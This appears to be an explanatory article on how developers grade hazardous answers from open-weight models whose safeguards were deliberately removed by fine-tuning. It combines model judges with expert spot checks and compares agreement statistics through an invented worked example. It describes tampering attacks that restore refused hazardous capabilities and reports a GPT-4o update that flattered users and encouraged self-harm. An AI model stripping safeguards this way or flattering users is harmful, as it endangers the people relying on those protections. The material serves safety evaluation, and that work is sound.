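# Combining model judges with expert spot checks to grade hazardous answers from tampered open-weight models

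## Why combine model judges with expert spot checks?

Before releasing a language model for anyone to download, some developers try to remove its dangerous knowledge or train it to refuse dangerous requests. To test whether these protections hold, they try to undo them by tampering with the model, then ask it hazardous questions. Someone must then judge whether each answer is correct and would help a person who meant harm. Few people have both the knowledge and the permission to do this, and a thorough test produces many thousands of answers. One solution is to have a second language model grade every answer while experts grade a chosen sample. The experts' grades can then be used to correct the second model's.

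### Open weights and tampering

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use the term open-weight for models "whose weights are publicly available to download". A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it released the weights and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

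Developers of open-weight models cannot stop people from changing the copies they download. Tampering means altering a model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes while running, in a way that weakens its safeguards. People usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on new texts. Tampering need not be malicious. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues found in *TamperBench* (2026) that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. An *attacked checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights that someone has deliberately altered to remove the model's safeguards.

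Testers make attacked checkpoints themselves because the released version can understate the model's capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before its release. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team trained it further, it passed the human experts' score of about 20%. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

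### Multiple choice and free answers

The easiest way to measure the capabilities an attack has restored is a multiple-choice test. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. A program checks the model's choices against a key, so no person has to read them.

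Some of the score, however, comes from skill at taking tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with dangerous biology material filtered out, and needed to know how much the models had failed to learn. They found that always picking the longest option in the biology part of WMDP scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They then showed three other models the options without the questions, and each got at least half of them right. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. A model trained on unfiltered text scored 73% on those 405 and 43% on the remaining 868, though part of that gap may only mean that the guessable questions were easier.

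O'Brien and colleagues also built a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. One kind of tampering looked surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version but failed on this one. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, the tampering raised the multiple-choice score without restoring the model's knowledge.

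Multiple-choice tests have a second weakness, which would remain even if they were free of shortcuts. Someone looking for help has no list of options and needs the model to write out the explanation. A model may recognise a correct sentence that it could not have produced, or write a fluent page that is wrong at the one point that matters. Testers therefore also ask open-ended questions. Wallace and colleagues used both formats and had a model grade the long-form answers against detailed rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Multiple choice is still a reasonable first check on whether knowledge remains in the weights. Free answers are closer to what a misuser would receive, but grading them requires a competent reader.

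### How the answers multiply

The price of grading depends on the number of answers, and published attack suites give an idea of the scale. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a training method that aims to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. The team tested it with 26 attacks in biosecurity, 24 in chemical security and 24 in cybersecurity, which varied in their data and fine-tuning settings. They ran each attack three times, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run), because the result of a single run may be due to luck. Testing this one method therefore produced 222 attacked checkpoints from 74 attacks, before any comparison with rival methods.

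O'Brien and colleagues ran fewer but much longer attacks. They put each model through four runs of adversarial fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps (small updates of the weights), compared with a default of 500 steps for the TAR attacks. They repeated their other attacks three times each. Hossain and colleagues tested more broadly, running 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, or 7,560 trials in all.

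Testers cannot safely drop attacks from these lists, because a safeguard that withstands one attack often fails against another. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody yet understands in general which attack settings a test needs. Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks to their suite as they found ones that broke earlier versions of their method, and the final version still resisted some kinds of fine-tuning less well than others.

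These suites were practical to run because software did the scoring. With open-ended questions, the grading work also grows with the number of questions and the number of answers collected for each. Testers would learn little from one answer per question, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The same question can draw a refusal, an error and a correct explanation on successive tries, and a misuser can simply ask again. Putting 50 open questions to each of the 222 TAR checkpoints and collecting ten answers to each question would produce 111,000 answers. At ten minutes apiece, reading them would take 18,500 hours, close to ten years of full-time work for one person.

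### Too few experts, and a judge that needs checking

Few people can do that reading, because it takes both specialist knowledge and permission to see the material. Wallace and colleagues counted as experts only people with a doctorate in a relevant field of biology and at least a year of laboratory work, and they recruited twelve of them to set the human baseline on one new benchmark. A correct answer from an attacked checkpoint is itself hazardous text, so it cannot be sent to crowd-work sites or by ordinary e-mail. It has to stay on controlled machines, and its readers need approval from their employer or, in some cases, their government. A *cleared expert* is a specialist with both the knowledge and the permission to read and grade such material. Even the marking schemes can be sensitive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared machine grading methods for the research institute RAND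 in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They printed the rubrics for essays but withheld those for two biology benchmarks as information hazards.

Expert grading is also expensive. Dev and colleagues write that it is often infeasible for language-model tests, and one of their benchmarks, in which three doctoral-level biologists grade every answer, has only 48 questions. Subjects that aren't dangerous have the same problem. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) put the grading time for one long-form exam in a large computer-science course at hundreds of grader-hours.

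A *model judge*, a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's answers, removes that bottleneck. In the RAND comparison, it took less than a thousandth of the time and money that graders without expert training did. But its errors can be large and hard to detect from its grades alone. On the computer-science exam, Habibullah and colleagues found that the best judge agreed more closely with the human marks than two human graders agreed with each other. Yet after a short instruction to act as a strict grader, 14 of 17 open-weight judges gave marks far from the human ones, and three of them stopped grading altogether. A tester who had not compared the harsh marks with human ones might have concluded that the students had done badly.

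*Skewed Score* (2025) presents a statistical framework for checking model graders and examines whether a judge's disagreements with people are random noise or a consistent pattern. One known pattern is that judges tend to give higher scores to answers from their own underlying model. Grading more answers reduces random noise but not this bias.

Tampering can damage a model while making it more compliant. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack settings with the highest harmfulness score and placed no limit on the damage, one model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Their score rewards compliance, specificity and a convincing manner, all of which a model can still show after losing most of its knowledge. Telling a convincing answer from a correct one takes subject expertise, where model judges have their weakest record. Their measured accuracy varies a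 good deal with the field and the rubric. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their judge matched human experts in biology, but they called the finding preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study.

### An invented test

In a made-up example, a developer asks each of 20 attacked checkpoints 50 open-ended questions, ten times each. This produces 10,000 *generations*, each a free-text answer to one question. An expert who read them all would grade 500 as correct and usable hazardous content. The *hazardous-answer rate* is the share of generations an expert would grade that way, here 5%. Experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, so "truly hazardous" is shorthand for what a cleared expert would decide.

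The judge grades all 10,000. An answer is *flagged* when the judge grades it as correct and usable hazardous content. Setting the judge's verdicts against the experts' gives four groups:

| | Expert: hazardous | Expert: not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 400 | 475 (false flags) | 875 |
| Judge: not flagged | 100 (misses) | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

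The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly hazardous answers that it flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Its *specificity* is the share of the other answers that it leaves unflagged, here 9,025 of 9,500, or 95%. Even at these rates, fewer than half of the flagged answers (400 of 875) are hazardous, because harmless answers are so much more common that the 5% flagged by mistake (475) outnumber the hazardous answers the judge catches.

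Misses make a safeguard look stronger than it is, since each one is a hazardous answer that the judge's tally leaves out. False flags make it look weaker. In this case the false flags win, and the judge on its own would report a rate of 8.75% where the truth is 5%. The balance shifts with the true rate. If that rate is *p* and the judge's accuracy stays the same, the share of answers it flags is

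0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*),

which equals *p* only when *p* is 20%. Below that point the judge overstates the danger and above it the judge understates it. An unprotected model that gave hazardous answers 60% of the time would appear to give them 50% of the time, while a perfectly protected one would appear to give them 5% of the time. The measured benefit of a perfect safeguard would shrink from 60 percentage points to 45.

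The two errors also have different consequences. A false flag may delay a release or lead a developer to repair a safeguard that was working. A miss may contribute to the release of a model that no one can withdraw.

Experts could grade every answer themselves, but at an assumed ten minutes each, that would take about 1,670 hours. The non-expert graders in the RAND study graded 48 answers in about four hours, or five minutes each, but an expert who has to check whether a long technical answer would really work may well need longer. Even at five minutes each, grading every answer would take more than 800 hours. The developer in the example can pay for 400 readings, about 67 hours of work, which covers 4% of the answers, or 20 per checkpoint.

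An *audit* is expert grading of a chosen subset of the answers the judge has already graded, and a *triage design* is the rule that decides which answers also go to an expert. The developer might draw the 400 answers for the audit at random from the full set, or divide the set into *strata*, such as flagged and unflagged answers, and draw a separate sample from each. The choice matters because of *verification bias*, the error that occurs when the judge's own verdict decides which answers get an expert grade. If experts graded only flagged answers, for instance, they would find none of the 100 misses. Even when experts do grade unflagged answers, finding the misses is slow. About one unflagged answer in 91 is hazardous, so an expert who spent nearly 17 hours grading 100 unflagged answers, drawn at random, should expect to find about one miss.

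## How is agreement between a judge and an expert measured?

Percent agreement, the obvious measure, is the share of answers to which the judge and the expert give the same grade. When few answers are hazardous, it can favor a judge that catches none of them. In the invented test, the judge and the expert agree on the 400 hazardous answers that the judge flags and the 9,025 non-hazardous answers that it doesn't, or 94.25% of the 10,000 answers. A judge that never flagged anything would disagree with the expert only on the 500 hazardous answers, so it would score 95% despite being worthless as a safety check.

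### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system in which several judges check whether an attack has made a model misbehave, uses the standard formula:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader flagged the same share of answers but chose them at random. The judge flags 8.75% of answers and the expert 5%. By chance, both would flag an answer 0.0875 × 0.05 = 0.4% of the time and leave it unflagged 0.9125 × 0.95 = 86.7% of the time. *P*ₑ is therefore 0.871, and kappa is (0.9425 − 0.871) / (1 − 0.871), or about 0.55. For the judge that never flags, *P*ₑ equals *P*ₒ and kappa is zero.

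Kappa also changes with the test set. Suppose half the answers were hazardous and the judge still caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Percent agreement would fall to 87.5%, chance agreement would fall to 50%, and kappa would rise to 0.75. On the verbal scale of Landis and Koch, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces, the judge would move from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement even though its error rates had not changed. Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *AdversaBench* calls anything from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) concludes that researchers cannot reliably compare kappa values across studies.

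Two graders can agree almost always and still have a low kappa, which statisticians have called a paradox since Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990. The drop in kappa is partly real, because when hazardous answers are rare, most agreement is on easy harmless cases, and the low kappa reflects how many of the judge's flags are false. But a kappa of 0.55 is not a fixed property of the judge, since it also depends on how common hazardous answers are.

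### AC1, alpha and weighted kappa

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two graders and two grades, *P*ₑ becomes 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the two graders flag. This never exceeds 0.5, so a rare label no longer lowers the score. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes a medical example in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. Observed agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The paper recommends using AC1 in every case.

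In that example, one evaluator never used the "community" label and the other two used it four and six times, so the high AC1 comes almost entirely from agreement on the common label. The problem is worse in the invented test, where the judge has an AC1 of 0.93 and a judge that never flags an answer has 0.95. AC1 is therefore no use for choosing a judge here, whatever its merits where both labels matter equally. Geijer and colleagues add that Landis and Koch's labels for strength of agreement do not apply to AC1.

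Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate expected if all the grades were pooled and dealt out again at random. In the example the two rates are 5.75% and 12.8%, which gives 0.55. Alpha allows any number of graders, any type of scale and missing grades, which suits a project where a dozen experts each read a different part of the material. But it depends on how rare a category is, much as kappa does, and according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, all kappa-like measures share this problem. Geijer and colleagues also object that alpha does not separate systematic bias from random error. In the example, 475 of the 575 disagreements are false flags, so the judge clearly leans towards flagging, but an alpha of 0.55 does not show this.

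Many rubrics use a graded scale instead of yes or no. Weighted kappa then counts near misses as partial agreement, with penalties that grow in proportion to the distance between the two grades (linear weights) or to its square (quadratic weights). Suppose experts grade 400 answers, 100 at each grade from 0 to 3, and a judge matches them except that it gives a 2 to every answer they graded 3. Plain kappa is 0.67, linear weighted kappa 0.78 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.88. If the developer counts only grade 3 as hazardous, this judge misses every hazardous answer. Weighted kappa therefore needs to be reported with its weights and with a separate check of agreement at the grade on which the decision depends.

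The table shows each measure for the invented judge, which has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity throughout, and for the judge that never flags an answer.

| | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Sensitivity minus false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge, 1% hazardous | 94.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Invented judge, 5% hazardous | 94.3% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
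| Invented judge, 50% hazardous | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Never flags, 5% hazardous | 95.0% | 0 | −0.03 | 0.95 | 0 |

### Two error rates

The last column is Youden's J: sensitivity minus the false-flag rate, or equivalently sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose judges by it, because J is the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences between models. The invented judge has a J of 0.75, which is why a perfect safeguard's 60-point benefit came out as 45. (Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1.)

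Two judges graded the same 1,000 answers, of which 83 broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 91.7%. B also had the higher Cohen's kappa, 0.42 against 0.38, calculated from the same counts. A had the higher Youden's J (the share of violations caught minus the share of other answers wrongly flagged), 0.61 against 0.49, and would show differences between models more clearly.

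The same problem arises when most answers are correct. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 judged those answers with 84% accuracy. The team calculated that measuring this judge's errors well enough to correct for them would have taken about four times as many human labels as grading a random sample directly.

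J weighs the two error rates equally, so it hides a difference that matters when grading hazardous content. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a J of 0.75, and so does one with 76% sensitivity and 99% specificity. On the 10,000 invented answers, the first would miss 25 hazardous answers and raise 1,900 false flags, while the second would miss 120 and raise 95. A developer who fears releasing a dangerous model would prefer the first judge, while one who mainly wants to save the experts' time would prefer the second. Collot and colleagues advise checking the two error rates separately. They also warn that J assumes a judge has the same error rates on every model it grades.

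Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, rather than combining them in a single agreement figure, also shows that sensitivity is measured much less precisely. If the developer used all 400 expert readings on a random sample, about 20 of the answers would be hazardous. If the judge caught 16 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 58% to 92%. The interval for specificity, based on the other 380 answers, would run from about 92% to 97%.

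### When the experts disagree

So far the expert's grade has been treated as correct, but experts also make mistakes. Suppose that each expert recognises 90% of the answers a full panel would call hazardous, wrongly marks 2% of the others as hazardous, and makes these mistakes independently of colleagues. Where 5% of answers are hazardous, two such experts would agree on 95% of answers, but with a kappa of only 0.61. If that figure is taken as the ceiling for a judge, a kappa of 0.55 is close to it, and most of the experts would also fail to meet a requirement of 0.8.

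One expert's mistakes also make the judge look worse than it is. Because harmless answers are so common, nearly 30% of the answers that this expert marks hazardous would be harmless. Measured against this expert alone, the invented judge's kappa would drop from 0.55 to 0.45 and its sensitivity from 80% to 58%. If three experts graded each answer and the majority decided, the measured sensitivity would rise back to 78%, but 400 readings would cover only 133 answers.

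Adjudication takes less expert time. Two experts grade independently, and where they differ, a third expert decides or the two discuss the answer. Their independent grades need to be kept, since agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how hard the task was. Re-reading only the answers on which the judge and the expert disagree would save more time, but it biases measured agreement upward, because corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, and answers that both got wrong are never reviewed.

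Some statistical tests use agreement among experts to decide whether a judge can replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the absent person did. The same people must grade every item, which is seldom possible when experts are scarce. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human grades for each item, swaps one at random for the model's grade, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the human one. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items, and the model passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than a tenth in at least 95% of them. For instance, if three experts had an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement would be 0.40, and the swap would have to add less than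 0.04.

With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset. The outcome depended mostly on the task. On one dataset where people agreed very closely (alpha of 0.90), no mixed panel had an alpha above 0.61. Omar and colleagues also checked the test on images with known labels. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

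A pass means that the judge is about as good as a typical member of the panel. It does not show that the panel is right, because no test built on human grades can detect an error that the judge and the experts share. A pass also means little if the experts barely agree. In simulations, a model grading at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. They found that about 100 items often suffice, though yes-or-no grades need more. For the invented developer, having three experts read 100 answers would use 300 of the 400 readings, and only about five of those answers would be hazardous.

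### Blinding and the choice of answers

An expert who sees that the judge has flagged an answer may look harder for something hazardous in it, or may defer to the judge on a close call. Either habit raises agreement without making the judge more accurate. Blinding prevents this by hiding the judge's grade and explanation, and also which pile an answer came from, since knowing that a batch contains only flagged answers reveals the judge's verdict. The source model should also be hidden, because an expert who expects an attacked checkpoint to be dangerous, or a protected one to be safe, may grade accordingly. This requires removing the labels and shuffling answers from all the models together. Blinding is never complete, because garbled prose may reveal that an answer came from a badly damaged checkpoint.

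The choice of answers in a study can affect its result as much as the choice of judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested judges on 534 items, about half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. The best judge had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are right), of 0.96. If that score came from 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity, the same judge would score about 0.71 on material where 5% of answers were hazardous. One person labelled every item, so the study has no measure of agreement between people to compare with the 0.96.

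A balanced set is still a sensible design because it contains enough hazardous answers to measure sensitivity properly, but the developer has to carry over the two error rates, not the overall score. Even those rates can shift with the difficulty of the material. If 5,500 of the 9,500 harmless answers in the invented test were plain refusals, which the judge never flags, all 475 false flags would fall on the 4,000 real attempts, and specificity on those would be 88% instead of 95%. A study that left out the refusals would therefore find a lower specificity than one that kept them, and both figures would be correct.

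### Choosing a small subset

Because expert grades are scarce, some researchers have looked for subsets of answers that give a better estimate of a judge's reliability than a random draw does. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models' grades in place of the missing human ones. Several models grade every answer, and a program calculates how well the judge agrees with them on the whole set. The program then draws 20 random subsets, each of the size the experts can grade, and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole set. The experts grade only that subset.

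Across five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 items, Metric Match lowered the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and reached the same error with about a third fewer human grades. The gain is less dependable for someone who will run the procedure only once. Metric Match beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when results were averaged over 40 repetitions, but in only 54% of single trials. For Krippendorff's alpha, the single-trial figure fell to 47% at 50 items.

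There are further reasons for caution with hazardous answers. Unell and colleagues tested the method on graded scales, with human scores averaged over several raters, and not on rare yes-or-no labels. A subset of 50 from the invented test would hold two or three hazardous answers however it was picked. The method also depends on the other models' grades varying across subsets as human grades do, which is doubtful where every model grades the same wrong answer as correct. Its typical error is smaller than that of random sampling, but it lacks random sampling's guarantee that the estimate will be right, or nearly right, on average. That may be acceptable for a team deciding which of several judges to develop further, but a random sample, with its valid margin of error, is more useful to a developer who must defend a safety claim to outsiders.

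## How closely do model judges match experts on hazardous science?

Few published studies compare model judges with experts on hazardous science. Most are small, and many use older models as judges. In general, judges rank answers roughly as experts would, but they can score them far too high, and they miss mistakes that would make an answer useless in practice. A developer who wants to know how many answers are hazardous needs accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking.

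### Distance from the experts' scores

RAND has published two studies of judges in biology. In the first, from 2025, Persaud and colleagues used a judge to compare how well 11 models could write instructions for common laboratory techniques, which stood in for dangerous work. Their finding that the judge matched experts was preliminary, and they listed unsolved problems in designing their rubrics, such as how to handle the order of steps. A rubric that checks only whether each step appears would give full marks to instructions that are unusable because the steps are in the wrong order.

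For the second study, Dev and colleagues used answers to their 48-question biology benchmark from Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model released in 2023. Each answer had its own checklist of one to 22 items, and the study treated the average of the three biologists' grades as the correct grade. The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), all released in 2024 or 2025.

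The team measured normalised mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On a ten-item checklist, an error of 0.12 means that the judge was off by 1.2 points on average.

Dev and colleagues tried five ways of instructing a judge. The simplest put the experts' rubric into a single prompt. Metaprompting had a model rewrite the rubric first. The list-of-items method asked about one checklist item at a time and added up the points. Criteria decomposition, which the team did not apply to the biology answers, broke a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. In the fifth method, a program called DSPy tuned the prompt automatically, with synthetic answers as practice material. The errors on the biology answers were:

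| Judge | Single prompt | One item at a time | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

GPT-4.1 with the single prompt came closest to the experts, although its 95% confidence interval (0.086 to 0.163) includes most of the other good results. The smaller judges did better when they evaluated one item at a time. Elaborate prompts sometimes increased error sharply. On a separate benchmark of whether models comply with harmful requests, metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436.

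Three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology graded the same 48 answers, with an average error of 0.187. In a simple regression, GPT-4.1 was ahead of them by 5.3 percentage points, a statistically significant lead. When the regression also allowed for differences between individual graders, the lead shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. The team calculated that the study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 8 points, so this result does not show that the judge and the assistants were equally accurate.

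Neither result measures how many hazardous answers a judge would miss. Suppose an answer counts as hazardous if it earns at least eight of ten checklist items. A judge that is usually off by about one point will be right about answers that earn three but unreliable on those that earn seven, eight or nine. An attacked version of a strong model may well produce more answers near that threshold than Mistral-7B did.

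The average error also doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this direction on chemical and biological material. Three experts scored 50 conversations for how firmly a model had refused dangerous help, and 50 answers for how usable their harmful content was. They scored from 0 to 100 without seeing the models' names or the judge's scores. The experts agreed closely with one another. Their intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when graders give identical scores, was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. The intraclass correlation between the judge and the experts' average was about 0.51 for both. The judge matched the experts' ranking better than their scores, with rank correlations of 0.78 for the conversations and 0.63 for the answers.

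On the conversations, where a higher score means that the model held firm, the judge scored 23.8 points above the experts. On the answers, where a higher score means more usable harmful content, it scored 18.4 points above them. The judge therefore made models look both better defended and more dangerous than the experts did. If a developer counted answers scoring 60 or more as hazardous, the judge's average of 60.4 would meet that threshold, but the experts' average of 42 for the same answers would not.

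Subtracting a constant would not correct these scores, because the judge was 17 points too high on the conversations it called safe and 40 points too high on the eight it called unsafe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better. The experts also applied different standards, with average scores of 46, 44 and 36 on the answers.

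### Choosing the better of two answers

Some graders compare answers instead of scoring each one alone. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested a comparison grader in chemistry against a keyword rubric, which counts how many technical terms from a prepared list appear in an answer. The comparison grader uses a judge model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to compare the answer with several reference answers, score each on three or four sub-goals and average the differences. The reference answers need not be correct, because they are only a fixed point of comparison.

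Specialists read 120 pairs of answers to four questions and judged which answer in each pair would work better. The comparison grader matched the experts' choice in 88% of pairs, the keyword rubric matched it in 75%, and a rule that always picked the longer answer matched it in 72%. Guessing would match it in about half.

With 120 pairs, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about six to eight points, so the study gives no good evidence that the keyword rubric beat the length rule. The comparison grader's 13-point lead is harder to explain by chance, but it may not hold for other questions, since the study used only four.

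Choosing between two answers is also easier than deciding whether either one is hazardous. The pairs came from models of differing ability, and one answer can be better than the other even when both are useless. The experts then read the judge's written comparisons and rated 72% of them at least four out of five for usefulness and accuracy. These ratings are weaker evidence than the 88% figure, because fluent writing may make an argument more convincing than it deserves to be.

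### Newer judges on harmless subjects

Several studies from 2026 tested stronger judges on work that was not hazardous. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade AI systems on repairing faulty protocols for ordinary biology experiments and on three related tasks. Eight biologists rescored 30% of the answers. Two of them scored each answer independently, without knowing which system had produced it or what score the judges had given it. Across the tasks, the experts' average differed from the judges' by between −1.6 and +1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

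A judge's average score can match the experts' even when its individual grades differ from theirs. A judge that gave half the answers 20 points too many and the other half 20 too few would show no gap in the average. Li and colleagues give no figure for answer-by-answer agreement. In the invented test, a judge with 100 misses and 100 false flags would report the correct hazardous-answer rate of 5%, even though a fifth of its flags would be wrong.

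In cybersecurity, *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on defensive work after a break-in. Each step's final score was the average of grades from three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A security expert who had not seen the judges' grades marked ten attempts at each of 60 steps. Quadratic weighted kappa between the expert's and judges' scores was 0.94, and the scores differed by at most one point for 98% of the steps. Because the study used only one expert, it does not measure how closely two experts would have agreed.

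The judges in *SecRespond* were slightly stricter than the expert. In a test for hazardous knowledge, such strictness understates the danger, though it is a cautious error when the goal is to avoid exaggerating an AI system's skill.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared model judges with five experts on three scores. On each score, the judges' agreement with the experts' combined verdict fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. On one score, it only matched the lowest pair, with a kappa of 0.82 against a range of 0.82 to 0.91. The comparison also favors the judges, because a combined verdict contains less random error than one expert's grade.

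A biology benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), tested its model judge against three experts using the alternative annotator test. The judge passed, but it was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it. For a hazardous question, developers may have no verified answer, or may be unwilling to send one to a judge on another company's servers.

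High agreement can also come from easy material. In *ChemExplain* (2026), GPT-5.2 and eight chemists rated 600 exam questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement on AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales, was 0.919 between the judge and the experts and 0.913 among the experts. But the judge had already accepted all 600 questions with an average rating of at least 4. If most of the experts' ratings were also 4 or 5, high agreement would take little skill. Rating the quality of questions is also a different skill from finding an error in an answer.

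### Missed mistakes

Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested whether their graders could find mistakes. They had GPT-4.1 insert realistic errors, such as a changed quantity or steps in the wrong order, into high-quality answers. The comparison grader caught 50.9% of these errors and lowered the score, while the keyword rubric caught 10.5%. In hazardous chemistry, one such error can make a whole procedure fail, so even the better grader often gave credit to answers that might not work.

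When a judge looking for hazardous content overlooks a mistake, it usually flags a harmless answer as hazardous. Suppose 800 of the 9,500 harmless answers in the invented test were correct except for one fatal mistake, and a judge flagged every answer whose mistake it overlooked. A judge that caught 50.9% of the mistakes would wrongly flag 393 of these answers, and one that caught 10.5% would wrongly flag 716. Even if each judge made no other false flags and still caught 400 of the 500 hazardous answers, the measured rate of hazardous answers would be 7.9% with the first judge and 11.2% with the second, compared with a true rate of 5%.

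Stronger models still have trouble with this. Li and colleagues tested several on 2,000 ordinary laboratory protocols, each with one planted error of one of four kinds. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, named the right kind of error in 65% of protocols, and its repairs scored 45 out of 100. These scores may understate how well the model would do as a judge, because repairing a protocol is harder than noticing that something is wrong with it. They may also overstate it, because every protocol contained an error, while a judge has to decide whether there is one.

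Judges also make the opposite error of objecting to correct content. Kaunismaa and colleagues warn that their judge sometimes made false claims that distorted its scores. They repeated each comparison and averaged the results, reasoning that an invented objection is less likely to recur. Repetition cannot remove an error that the judge makes consistently. The judge's arguments were also less consistent when the two answers were close in quality. An invented objection to a correct hazardous answer could cause a miss.

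Planted errors show which mistakes a judge overlooks, but not all mistakes are equally serious. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test that pairs correct records of an AI agent's clinical work with copies that contain a planted fault. The researchers count separately how often judges miss the faults with the greatest potential for harm. They also check whether judges who see only the final answer can detect a fault that leaves that answer unchanged. A similar test for hazardous science would need experts to decide which mistakes are fatal, but only once, when building the test set.

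### Credit for matching terms

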